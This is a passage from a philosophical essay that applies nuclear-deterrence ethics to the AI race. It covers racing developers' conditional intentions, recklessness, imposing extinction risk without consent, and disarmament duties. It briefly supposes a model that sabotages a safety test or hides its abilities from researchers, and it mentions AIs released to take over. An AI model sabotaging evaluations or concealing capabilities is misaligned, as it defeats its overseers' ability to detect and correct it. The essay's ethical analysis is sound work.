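McMahan accepts the claim about use, since nearly all such attacks would either target civilians or do harm out of proportion to any good they achieved. He also accepts, for the reasons above, that real deterrence involves the intention, but he disputes the wrongful intentions principle.

McMahan first asks why the intention would be wrong. If it is wrong because it makes the act more likely, then we should also count the attacks it prevents, and the argument becomes an ordinary weighing of consequences. Some writers say instead that the intention corrupts whoever has it. McMahan finds this bizarre, because it treats the people who run the deterrent as its victims. So the principle must mean that the intention is wrong in itself.

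If the intention is wrong but not absolutely wrong, a defender of deterrence can call it a real but minor evil, well worth accepting for peace and freedom. If it is absolutely wrong, McMahan thinks the argument proves far too much. No excuse is good enough for breaking an absolute prohibition, so he reasons that all such breaches must be equally wrong. Decades of peaceful deterrence would then be as wrong in themselves as destroying the enemy's cities, and he doubts that anybody believes this. The American bishops conditionally accepted deterrence but would never have accepted the burning of cities. The British writer Barrie Paskins condemned the intention outright but proposed only deep cuts in the arsenal. He compared the West to an adulterer who ought to end the affair, but not abruptly, because his mistress might kill herself.

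McMahan also describes two countries that face the same nuclear enemy. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate. Incertia's leaders have heard the Deontologist's Argument, so they have deliberately avoided deciding whether they would. The enemy senses their doubt and is more likely to attack Incertia. If the chance of an attack is 1% for Sinceria, which would certainly fire back, and 4% for Incertia, which would fire back half the time, then Incertia has a 2% chance of using its weapons. That is twice Sinceria's chance, yet only Sinceria is in the wrong under the Deontologist's Argument.

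In McMahan's other example, a head of state has sole control of the weapons and knows that he would never fire them. If he pretends otherwise, he will almost certainly save millions of people, and there is no chance that anyone will use the weapons. But his officers have to believe him, so they will sincerely intend to fire on his order. The Deontologist's Argument therefore rules out his policy, while McMahan thinks the leader has a duty to adopt it. Someone might answer that only the officers do wrong, since they are responsible for their own intentions, but then citizens who demand a deterrent do nothing wrong either, because only their leaders and officers have the intention. Few opponents of deterrence would want to accept that.

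McMahan thinks the examples show that people really object to the risk that somebody will deliberately use the weapons. He proposes replacing the principle with one on which it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that risks others doing it in one's name. Any deterrent that citizens of a democracy could support carries a risk that their government will commit mass murder with their authorisation. So, other things being equal, they shouldn't support it.

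Unlike the original argument, this one can be outweighed. Citizens may be justified in keeping deterrence if giving it up would be very much worse, and a lot depends on the size of the risk. In the case of N, the intention cuts the chance of an enemy attack by nine percentage points but leaves a 1% chance that N itself will massacre foreign civilians. Someone who only counts lives would accept that trade, but McMahan gives the 1% extra weight because N's own people would be the killers. He notes the strange consequence that a head of state who is bluffing is permitted to go ahead with his policy, but his citizens, who don't know he is bluffing, are not permitted to support it.

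### Dworkin's machines

In *Nuclear Intentions*, Gerald Dworkin (1985) thinks McMahan gave up on intentions too soon. He replies that two acts can both be forbidden without being equally wrong. Firing a six-chamber revolver at a baby is worse with six chambers loaded than with five, but nobody may do either. He also says that the bluffing leader's officers intend to obey orders, not to retaliate. That distinction seems weak when the order they train for is the order to launch.

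To show that intentions matter apart from risk, Dworkin compares two imaginary machines. One, which he takes from Kavka, catches half of all incoming missiles and sends them to targets that its owner has chosen, and the owner has chosen the enemy's cities. The other simply bounces half the missiles back to wherever they came from. If the enemy keeps many of its missiles near cities, the two machines might kill the same number of civilians. Dworkin would allow the bouncing machine and forbid the other. If the enemy moved its people out of the cities, the owner of the aimed machine would have to aim at them again, because the plan works only if they are in danger. The owner of the bouncing machine could be glad that they were safe. (He accepts that his view would allow a machine that bounced missiles onto Switzerland, whose citizens are no more to blame for the attack than the enemy's civilians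 are.)

Kavka concedes that the bouncing machine's owner may have better values, but he doesn't think it follows that the other owner acts wrongly. A man who throws dynamite out of a window to save his family puts passers-by at risk, and Kavka thinks this is permissible if the risk to them is low enough. Dworkin could answer that the man doesn't need the passers-by, since the dynamite would be just as far from his family if the street were empty.

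Most writers ask whether retaliating would be wrong and work back to the threat. Dworkin starts by asking whether we are entitled to make the threat, and thinks that if we are, we need no further moral permission to carry it out. To be entitled, we must be able to justify the threat to the people it endangers. That is easy with an aggressor, who can avoid the harm by not attacking. It is much harder with a Soviet child, who can't stop the attack and would face no danger from American weapons if America had none. In the case of N, somebody would have to explain to the enemy's civilians why 400,000 of them, on average, should die for the sake of people in another country.

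Kavka considers this too demanding, because we quarantine people with infectious diseases even when it leaves them worse off, and we allow cars even though they endanger people who don't drive. Dworkin had already said that cars are different, because nobody would accept an institution that killed as many people on purpose. Kavka replies that we accept the family, even though parents deliberately injure thousands of children every year. The example is clever but not very good, because the benefits of family life don't depend on the violence, whereas a deterrent aimed at cities works only because it endangers the people in them.

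### What the debate settled

The philosophers did establish that "it would be wrong to use these weapons, so it is wrong to have them" is incomplete without the wrongful intentions principle, or something like McMahan's replacement, and facts about what the people in charge are ready to do. But the fact that nobody has fired the weapons doesn't show that the policy is morally acceptable, and Kavka counted the risk of firing them against it. His paradoxes arise only if the intention is necessary, likely to work and clearly better than the alternatives, so a country that could deter just as well in some other way can't appeal to them.

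They never agreed on whether an intention can be wrong in itself, or whether it matters only for the danger it creates and what it reveals about a person's character. They also disagreed about whether real deterrence fits Kavka's description. Lewis thought the description so unlike real deterrence that the paradox did "nothing but mischief" in public debate, while Kavka thought the most reliable deterrent might well require the immoral intention. The best evidence would be what leaders decide after a nuclear attack, but as Kenny says, even they don't know that in advance.

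Rejecting the principle didn't settle the policy either, since McMahan rejected it and still opposed deterrence. Kenny asked what a country should do if deterrence fails, which is an awkward question for anyone who thinks making the threat is right but carrying it out is wrong. Kavka answers that the country should strike only targets far from cities, if it strikes at all. But a government that said so publicly would weaken its threat, so citizens who agree with Kavka can't expect their leaders to tell them whether they share his view.

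## Do developers who race have a wrongful intention?

The wrongful intentions principle applies to a conditional plan only if it would be wrong to carry out the plan when the time came. Most philosophers in the nuclear debate agreed that burning cities after deterrence had failed would be wrong. In the AI debate, people defend at least three conditional plans that a critic might condemn in the same way:

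- to release an AI of doubtful safety if a careless rival is about to release its own
- to sabotage a rival's project if it gets close to superintelligence
- to keep building unless everybody else stops

It is much less obvious that these acts would be wrong.

### Releasing a doubtful AI before a rival does

Alexander (2026) writes in *Against SURA* that the careful companies would end Plan C by releasing a "hopefully-aligned superintelligence" just before the careless ones caught up.

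The word "hopefully" matters because the companies would have to release whatever they had when time ran out. They therefore intend to release their own superintelligence if a rival is about to release a worse one, even though theirs might kill everyone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful company's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 30% chance. If the careful company's release prevents the rival's, it makes everyone safer. Nuclear retaliation, as Kavka describes it, has no such benefit. But if the rival releases its system anyway, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%. So the release is the lesser evil only if the careful company's system then stops the rival from releasing its own, and the company has to intend that too.

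The release would also be wrong if the company could have stopped the rival some other way, for instance by getting a government to step in. Lewis advised presidents to intend a nuclear strike only if it would be right at the time, and a company could adopt Plan C on the same condition. A company that resolved to release its AI even if it could stop the rival another way would have a wrongful intention.

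### Sabotaging a rival's project

A state that practises Mutual Assured AI Malfunction intends to disable any rival project that threatens to give one country control of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that includes spoiling training runs, extorting insiders into tampering with a model, attacking power plants, firing missiles at datacentres, and finally threatening things unrelated to AI.

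Some of these acts are easy to defend. Sabotaging a training run would mostly cost its owners money, which is a small harm if the run had a serious chance of leading to everyone's death. Extorting an engineer is worse, and an attack on a power plant could cut off a hospital. A missile strike would probably kill people, and it could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and his co-authors think strikes on datacentres are probably unnecessary, but they include them on the ladder.

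A government could sincerely intend to go no further than hacking. But if the rival rebuilt, the government would have to back down or do something more violent. Kavka distinguished the risk of killing someone by accident from the risk of later deciding to kill, and a government that starts with hacking takes the second risk. If it would fight a wider war even after every earlier attack had failed and the war could no longer stop the AI, its intention is very close to the one in Kavka's nuclear case.

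The threat also has to be public. Hendrycks and his co-authors want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack. But they also recommend covert attacks, partly because training runs are so unpredictable that sabotage can pass for bad luck. Unnoticed sabotage may stop a project, but it doesn't deter anyone. And once everyone knows that rivals secretly sabotage training runs, an ordinary failed run could look like an attack.

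### Building until everyone else stops

On 6 December 2026, Amodei wrote on X that the American AI industry shouldn't pause unless China did too. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) quotes him as saying the chances of that are "very low", "but we should try". Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that he would also want other countries to be able to verify the pause.

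Developers who race intend to keep making AI more capable as long as a serious rival does the same. A nuclear power can intend to retaliate for decades without killing anyone, but these developers are already acting on their intention because such a rival exists. Judging them therefore doesn't require a principle about intentions. Their intention is innocent unless it is wrong to keep building while others do, in which case they are already doing wrong.

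"We'll stop if you stop" is also an offer, and a rival that would like a joint pause has a reason to accept it. But two developers can both make this offer sincerely and keep racing, each waiting for the other to stop first. Irving points out that a company that promises a conditional pause must act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and why, which companies tend not to do. A developer could make its offer more believable by saying in advance what evidence it would accept.

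### Do these intentions dissuade anyone?

Kavka defended the intention to retaliate only in special deterrent situations. The three AI intentions meet his conditions rather badly:

| Kavka's condition | Releasing at the last moment | Sabotaging a rival | Building until others stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intention is probably needed to prevent a grave wrong | No, since it isn't meant to prevent the rival's attempt | Perhaps, if agreements fail without it | Doubtful while nobody has tried a trial pause |
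| It will very probably succeed | No | Disputed | Unlikely, on Amodei's own estimate for China |
| The act would do roughly as much harm as the offence, or less | Only if the system is safer than the rival's and stops it | Yes for hacking, perhaps not for a wider war | Only if the developer is safer than its rivals |
| The act would be wrong when the time came | Not if it really is the lesser evil | Often not for hacking, but yes for a useless war | If so, it is wrong already |

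What matters most is whether a wrongful intention deters anyone, and one that doesn't has very little to recommend it. If nation N's intention to retaliate had left the chance of an attack at 10%, expected deaths would have risen from 5 million to 9 million, because every attack would have led to a second massacre.

Kavka wanted to exempt only deterrent intentions from the principle, meaning conditional intentions that people form to deter others from bringing about the condition. Companies following Plan C don't have that sort of intention, because they expect the rival to catch up and want to be ready when it does.

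A careful company could try to turn Plan C into a deterrent by announcing that it will release its superintelligence, ready or not, if anyone gets within a month of catching up. The announcement might deter a rival that was terrified of superintelligence, but the rivals that worry the company are careless largely because they aren't terrified. They would probably treat the announcement as a deadline.

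Sabotage fits Kavka's defence best, because its whole purpose is to discourage the rival from trying. It is doubtful that it would work, for the reasons MIRI gives. A government may not need Kavka's defence for the milder kinds of sabotage, since the act of stopping a project that might kill everyone can itself be justified.

There is some evidence that developers respond to each other's announcements. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes how the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September. But they were responding to a call to slow down, not to a threat to keep racing. Two weeks later, the pseudonymous rahulxyz (2026) complained in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that the companies had since released models that seemed to beat their previous best. Anthropic later delayed its training,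 so it has at least partly acted on its endorsement.

Kavka's defence therefore doesn't help supporters of Plan C. If the last-moment release would be the lesser evil, they don't need the defence, because they don't intend anything wrong. If the release would not be the lesser evil, they have no deterrent effect to weigh against their wrongful intention.

### Intending a safe AI and foreseeing the danger

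A developer's best reply is that it intends to build a safe AI and only foresees that it might fail and cause harm. Many moral philosophers, especially Catholic ones, think the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it matters, and explain why with the doctrine of double effect. On the usual version, a person may do something that also causes harm if the act isn't wrong in itself, the harm is neither the person's goal nor a means to it, and the good is great enough to justify the harm. A pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that some of the neighbours will die, may be justified, but one who bombs the neighbours to spread terror isn't.

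One way to tell the two pilots apart is to ask how they would feel if nobody died. The first would be relieved, while the second would have failed. A developer whose superintelligence turned out to be harmless would be delighted, so I think the reply works: racing developers don't intend a catastrophe. (It wouldn't work for a company that threatened to release a dangerous AI in order to frighten its rivals, because that company would be using the danger as a means.)

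In a footnote on double effect, Kavka gives an example that closely fits safety-minded AI researchers. A social worker joins a violent gang to reform it, expecting to pick up some of the gang's values. Kavka says believers in double effect might approve of joining, because the social worker's corruption is only a side effect.

But the doctrine doesn't excuse every harm that a person merely foresees. Pace imagines a social media site so addictive that its users are dying. Some worried people build a competitor that is just as deadly, planning to improve it once everyone has joined. Few of us would excuse them just because they don't intend any deaths.

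We would call them reckless, meaning that they knowingly take a serious risk with other people's lives without a good enough reason. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow down to 50. After reading the November essay, he changed that to 85. His own advice is to stop the car, whose driver certainly doesn't intend to go over the edge. (A racer would reply that we are all passengers in a second car too, and that it is going faster.)

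A critic who calls developers reckless has to show that they know about the risk and that nothing justifies taking it. Many plainly do know about it. Parekh relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Amodei wrote in September that building AI too fast is reckless. But he also thinks developers can make the risks very small. A person who sincerely believes that isn't reckless, though they may be negligent if they haven't checked carefully enough.

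It is harder to say what would justify the risk. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that some Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of this would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. The test went ahead because the calculated risk was smaller. Hubinger estimates that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone, which is over 33,000 times Compton's limit.

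A racer can fairly object that cancelling the test would have removed its danger, while a developer that stops leaves its rivals' systems in place. Whether racing is reckless therefore depends largely on whether the developer really lowers the total risk, and on how many reasonable precautions it has skipped. It is better to ask whether the developer is reckless than whether it intends to kill, but recklessness isn't a milder charge here. Courts usually treat reckless killing as less serious than murder, but the usual case doesn't put everybody at risk.

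### What would show that a developer means to stop?

Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Hardly anyone would call that conditional intention wrong, but it is hard to know whether the company would keep the promise.

Nobody outside Anthropic could catch it breaking this promise, because the promise depends on what its leaders believe. A stated threshold would help. For example, a company could say it will stop training if a model sabotages a safety test, or if its researchers can't show by a certain date that they would notice a model hiding its abilities. The pledge Anthropic withdrew in February was closer to a threshold of this kind.

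Outsiders also have to be able to tell whether the company has crossed the threshold. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have the same kind of access as employees. This is a real improvement, but the evaluators can report that the company has crossed its threshold only if the company has said what the threshold is.

Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait before using a new model to help build a better one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require that the public have had access to the model for at least 90 days. Under Patel's rule, a company that thought a model was too dangerous to release couldn't use it to build the next one either. This would partly halt the company's development, but it would also tempt the company to release a model it had doubts about.

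The most convincing evidence is what a company has already given up. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) adds that this wait could grow over time. For now it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law, which is partly reasonable, since a law would slow his rivals too.

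Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began improving itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would refuse to make it. Two weeks seems a small enough sacrifice that almost any company wanting good publicity would make it. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the sacrifice to hurt the company much.

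The training delay is better evidence. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. If its lead will be less than a month, as CA23 expects, that is longer than the whole lead. But the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if stopping meant giving up for good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

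### Bluffing about being ready to race

A developer might privately intend to stop but tell its rivals that it will race until they stop, hoping to get them to negotiate. In the nuclear case, a bluff deterred an enemy that believed it.

If a developer in an AI race bluffs that it will race, a rival that believes it may see no point in stopping, like the mistrustful firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A developer that promises to stop while planning to race might slow its rivals once, but they would have good reason to distrust its next offer.

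Bluffing about racing is much harder than bluffing about retaliation. A president can make a believable threat to retaliate by keeping missiles, without ever firing one. But nobody will believe that a developer is ready to race unless it keeps buying chips, hiring researchers and training better models, and doing all of that is racing.

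## May a developer impose a risk of extinction on people who have not agreed?

A developer who hopes to build a safe AI can still wrong people by endangering them. Several critics of nuclear deterrence thought its worst fault was that it wronged people in this way. McMahan came to that view after giving up the argument from intentions. In *Immoral Risks* (1985), the philosopher Douglas Lackey counted the people in danger. The five countries that practised deterrence had about 1.6 billion inhabitants, a third of humanity. The other two-thirds might die in the aftermath of a war between those countries, and most of them got little in return for bearing that risk.

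Lackey cites the legal scholar George Fletcher, who holds that it is fair to put others at risk only if they can put you at risk in the same way. Drivers meet this condition because they all endanger one another, but nuclear states don't, since countries without the bomb can't endanger them in return, and the nuclear states work hard to keep it that way. AI developers don't meet it either, except perhaps toward one another.

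Kavka was more permissive. He thought a nation may shift danger from its own people onto bystanders if the total benefits are much greater than the losses and the bystanders are very unlikely to be harmed. His man with the dynamite would be more virtuous if he stayed in the room and took the blast himself, but that is less clear if his family is in there with him. Kavka thought a nation is more like the man with a family, because most citizens who support deterrence do so largely to protect one another. Lackey wanted near certainty that deterrence would work. Kavka replied that the acceptable risk also depends on how bad the attack would be, so less than near certainty might be enough.

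An earlier calculation by Lackey weakens Kavka's comparison with cars. If a nuclear winter killed 200 million people outside the United States, American drivers, who killed about 20,000 people a year, would take 10,000 years to kill as many. Lackey doubted that deterrence could last that long without a catastrophe. The comparison is even weaker for AI, because Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade implies over 80 million expected deaths a year, compared with about 1.2 million on the world's roads. Kavka permits imposing a risk only if the harm is very unlikely, and nobody who shares Hubinger's estimate can say that it is.

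Kavka's nation makes its own people safer by endangering foreigners. A careful developer has a better case in one respect, because if it really lowers the risk of extinction, it lowers it for everybody. But the man in Kavka's example didn't make the dynamite, whereas the developer builds the dangerous technology itself, hoping to keep a careless rival from building something more dangerous.

### Extinction or rule by a rival

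Governments that race mainly fear being ruled by a rival. During the Cold War, people asked, crudely, whether it was better to be red or dead. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), McMahan asked how much extra risk of Soviet domination the West should accept to reduce the risk of nuclear war. He thought it should accept an increase at least as large as the reduction, because nuclear war would be far worse.

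McMahan expected that most people in the West would find life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people in the Soviet bloc already did. Anyone who preferred death to Soviet rule could still choose it, whereas a nuclear war would give no choice to those who would rather live. Many people in other countries might notice little change if the Soviets took over. He asked whether it was better to be a dissident in Poland in the 1980s or in Iran under the Shah, whom the United States had backed.

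His more distinctive claim is that it matters more that future generations exist than that they be spared from tyranny. One could object that people who never exist lose nothing, while people born under tyranny lose their freedom. McMahan answers with a point from Derek Parfit. Soviet domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so eventually everyone alive would owe their existence to it. If their lives were worth living, they couldn't complain that it had made them worse off. The reason to spare future generations from tyranny must therefore be impersonal, and McMahan thinks the impersonal reason to ensure that they exist is stronger.

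His argument rests on more than the number of lives. If only the number mattered, failing to settle a second planet could be as bad as letting humanity die out on this one. Extinction would also end the development of human culture and rob living people of much of what gives their work a point. This is why he rejects the argument that, since each of us should be willing to die for our country, we should all be willing to risk nuclear destruction for it. A soldier may accept the risk of death only because other people will survive.

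Kavka disagreed about how to choose. His Disaster Avoidance Principle is meant for cases in which we can rank the possible disasters and their probabilities but can't measure them. It tells us to minimise the chance that any disaster happens. These invented figures show how the two philosophers can part ways:

| | Keep the deterrent | Disarm alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 10% | 2% |
| Soviet domination | 1% | 11% |
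| Either disaster | 11% | 13% |

Kavka would keep the deterrent, because the total chance of disaster is 11% with it and 13% without it. McMahan would disarm, because that cuts the chance of war, the much worse disaster, by eight points and raises the chance of domination by only ten. He also objected that applying Kavka's principle takes more information than it seems to. We can't tell which total is smaller just from knowing that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament. We also have to compare the chance of domination under deterrence with the chance of war after disarmament, and McMahan thought it quite possible that this comparison went against deterrence.

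The same comparison can be made for AI, with extinction by AI in place of nuclear war and rule by whoever wins the AI race in place of Soviet domination. Holding back may not lower the risk of extinction much, since the rival could lose control of its own system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing brings a 15% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of rule by the rival, while holding back brings 12% and 25%. Holding back is then better only if extinction is more than about seven times as bad as the rival's rule. Anyone who counts future people as McMahan does will think it is. One conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom is that 10 million billion people could live on this planet in the future, more than a million times the number alive today.

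But McMahan assumed that Soviet domination would eventually end, which is much less safe to assume about a regime that controls advanced AI. Every past tyrant needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A ruler with obedient AI might not need them, and could pass the same system on indefinitely. If permanent tyranny took away a tenth of the value of every future life, extinction would still be ten times as bad, and holding back would be the better choice in the example. If tyranny took away half, extinction would be only twice as bad, and racing would be better. So McMahan's argument counts strongly against racing if the winner's rule would be temporary or tolerable, and much less if it would be permanent and dreadful.

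The comparison also depends on where you live. An American may fear Chinese rule and hope to keep a vote if the United States wins. Someone in Brazil would have no vote in either country but would die with everyone else if the winner lost control of its AI. If the United States races to keep China from dominating, the Brazilian shares the danger for a benefit that may be worth much less to her.

### Three standards for a 15% risk

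Suppose that a careless rival would build a superintelligence with a 20% chance of causing human extinction. A careful developer gets there first and stops the rival, so the world's risk falls to 15%, but the careful developer is now the source of all of it. We could judge this in at least three ways:

1. **Total expected harm.** The developer should do whatever leads to the fewest expected deaths, no matter who causes them.
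2. **Individual acceptance.** The developer may impose the risk only if it can give each person, taken one at a time, reasons that the person could reasonably accept.
3. **Actual consent.** The developer may impose the risk only if the people it endangers have really agreed.

If the only alternative is to let the rival build at a 20% risk, the developer should build by the standard of expected harm. With 8 billion people alive, this prevents 400 million expected deaths, whatever the company's character. But the standard compares all the options. Suppose the developer could first spend a year seeking a joint pause, with a one in four chance of success. If a pause would cut the risk to 4%, and the lost year would raise the developer's own risk to 17% if the talks failed, the overall risk would be 13.75%. Building at once would then be wrong, because it carries a 15% risk. Counting lives can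 also favour giving up a weapon. Lackey argued in 1982 that a nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed America. Deterrence was therefore justified only if it made war more than fifteen times less likely, and he didn't believe it did.

Individual acceptance is close to Dworkin's demand that a country justify its threats to the people they endanger. The developer does better by this standard than a nuclear power did, because it lowers each person's own chance of dying from 20% to 15% and so sacrifices no one for the sake of others. If the two systems would fail independently, there is a 17% chance that the developer saves everyone from a rival system that would have killed them, and a 12% chance that it kills everyone when the rival's system would have been harmless. If these two systems were the only options, a reasonable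 person would choose the developer's.

The same person could reasonably refuse if the developer had passed up a safer option to protect its profits. The year of negotiation would cut everybody's risk by another 1.25 points. Its main cost would be money lost by the company's investors, who would find it hard to justify to a stranger putting their returns before her life.

Another of Lackey's examples shows how much the individual view leaves out. A dictator holds a hundred prisoners. He will either execute one of them, chosen at random, or hold a lottery with a 1% chance that he executes them all. Each prisoner faces a 1% risk either way. Similarly, a technology that was certain to kill 1.2 billion people, chosen at random, would expose each of us to a 15% risk of death, and so would one with a 15% chance of killing everybody. No government would license the first. On McMahan's view the second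 is much worse, because it could leave nobody to carry on.

The developer fails the standard of actual consent because it hasn't asked, and it couldn't get unanimous agreement from 8 billion people if it did. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses a dilemma posed by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone has a veto, no large project can ever go ahead, but if anyone lacks one, some people face the risk without having consented to it. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit projects on this scale. He would settle for democratic consent, which would require elections centred on AI risk and voters who understood it. Even elections in both the United States and China would leave out most people, since the two countries together have only about a fifth of the world's population.

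Defenders of racing, such as one commenter in an online discussion of *When AI Builds Itself*, reply that abstaining also imposes a risk, because it leaves everyone facing a less careful rival's system. Strictly speaking, the rival imposes the 20% risk, not the company that stays out. But that distinction won't matter much to people who are about to die, and nobody consented to the rival's system either.

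I think this is a good reply to someone who wants the developer to do nothing, but it is a poor excuse for not asking the public's permission. A doctor may operate without permission on an unconscious patient who would die waiting, but she has to ask a patient who is awake, even if she is sure the operation is a good idea. The public can also be asked, and the companies have had years to do so.

### Coxon's charge of gambling with lives

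Coxon's complaint in September 2026 was largely about imposing this risk without consent. He wrote that the companies are "gambling with our lives", and CTech quotes him as saying that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". He added that executives and senior researchers may sound measured in public while expressing greater fear in private. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, similarly said that more senior employees are more concerned. This seriously weakens the argument that the public has quietly accepted the risk, because people can't accept a danger if those who understand it best play it down.

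Nolan quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says that Hubinger means it and has worked on the problem for almost a decade, since long before there was money in it. Hubinger's estimate of the risk is higher than most. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly bad. His estimate is for AI in general, not Anthropic alone, so he could consistently believe that the total risk would be higher if Anthropic, his employer, closed.

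Benton says the industry will soon expose everyone to "an unprecedented level of risk". He finds it unacceptable that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let outsiders check whether they meet minimum safety standards. These measures don't amount to consent, but informed consent is impossible without them. OpenAI, for example, began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, and reporters heard about it at a September briefing on a mathematical breakthrough.

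Häggström compares the companies to a taxi driver who sees a drawbridge starting to rise and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver, unlike the companies, at least asks. Citing coverage of American and British opinion from 2023 and 2025, Häggström says polls suggest that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. These polls are some evidence of how people would answer if the companies asked them to accept the risk, though a poll isn't a vote, and someone who wants everybody to slow down might still prefer a careful winner to a careless one.

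Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, wants more than consent. He has called for "cast-iron guarantees" of AI's safety before it is too late (Fortune, 2026). No frontier developer could offer such a guarantee today, so taking him literally would mean stopping development.

### Does utilitarianism make the gamble more likely?

Hendrycks argues in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that total utilitarianism, a moral theory popular at AI companies, makes those companies too willing to risk everyone's lives. The theory aims to maximise the sum of well-being across all sentient beings and gives no special weight to humans. If AIs are sentient and can feel more pleasure than humans can with the same resources, a total utilitarian could conclude that the best future has a great many blissful AIs and few or no people. Hendrycks cites a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman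 discuss a compromise that would give such AIs 99.99% of resources and leave humans the rest.

Hendrycks worries that if the public voted to keep humans in control of society, some employees who thought this would deprive the universe of an enormous amount of happiness might still release AIs that could take over. He doesn't claim that anyone in particular wants humanity to die. He quotes an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior to us, and another 5% because they think AI will be fitter to survive. These figures are one person's estimates, and Hendrycks's other evidence about the leading companies is largely about who has worked with, lived with or married people in the effective altruism movement, from which we can infer little about what they would do.

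Utilitarianism can also be a reason for great caution. If a good future would last a billion years, delaying it by ten years loses a hundred-millionth of it, while cutting the chance of losing it by one percentage point saves, on average, a million times as much. A utilitarian who believes this should strongly favor a pause, unless they don't count it as a loss if happy AIs replace us. Hendrycks is right to be alarmed by people who hold that view.

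Hendrycks suggests that once AI can do more of the research itself, the government should block the influence of "utilitarian insider threats" in AI companies. This remedy seems to me worse than his diagnosis. It would punish people for a philosophical view and do nothing about employees who would take the same gamble for money or national pride. A theory also isn't false just because most people dislike its conclusions, since slave owners would have disliked the conclusions of impartial morality too. Hendrycks has a stronger argument when he says that a small group shouldn't gamble with everyone's future, and that applies whatever the group believes.

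### Do AI's benefits make the risk acceptable?

AI might cure some of the same people it endangers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström reports that Aaronson would accept this risk because many other things threaten to wipe us out, and AI might save us from them. That is a fair point, since a world without advanced AI would still carry risk.

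But Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Aaronson's 2% is also far below the estimates of Hubinger and other insiders. Häggström won't name a figure of his own, but he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

Whether the risk is worth taking for someone also depends on how long they have left to live. Suppose AI had a 15% chance of killing everyone immediately and would otherwise add ten years to everybody's life. Someone with 15 years left would go from 15 expected years to 21.25, while a child with 75 years left would drop from 75 to 72.25. If each reasons sensibly from their own interests, they will disagree about whether to take the risk.

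These figures compare AI with no AI. If a rival is going to build it anyway, the rival's system would also bring cures, provided it didn't kill anyone, so the benefits give little reason to prefer one builder over another. They matter more in deciding how fast anyone should build. The child would do well to wait ten years for a safer system, but the older person might die before it arrived.

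## What does a duty to seek disarmament require of those who race?

Companies that race usually say they would prefer everyone to slow down but keep going because nobody has agreed to. If the lack of an agreement is their excuse, they ought to be trying hard to get one. The American bishops similarly accepted nuclear deterrence only as a step toward disarmament. International law also contains a duty to seek nuclear disarmament, and governments have argued for more than fifty years about what it requires.

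### Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every party, including those with nuclear weapons, agreed in Article VI to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The phrase "at an early date" applies to ending the arms race, but Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament and doesn't require any country to disarm alone.

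In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave an advisory opinion on whether a country may lawfully threaten or use nuclear weapons. The court found that doing so would generally break the laws of war, but it couldn't say whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this finding, and their president's casting vote decided it. They held unanimously that states must both pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion.

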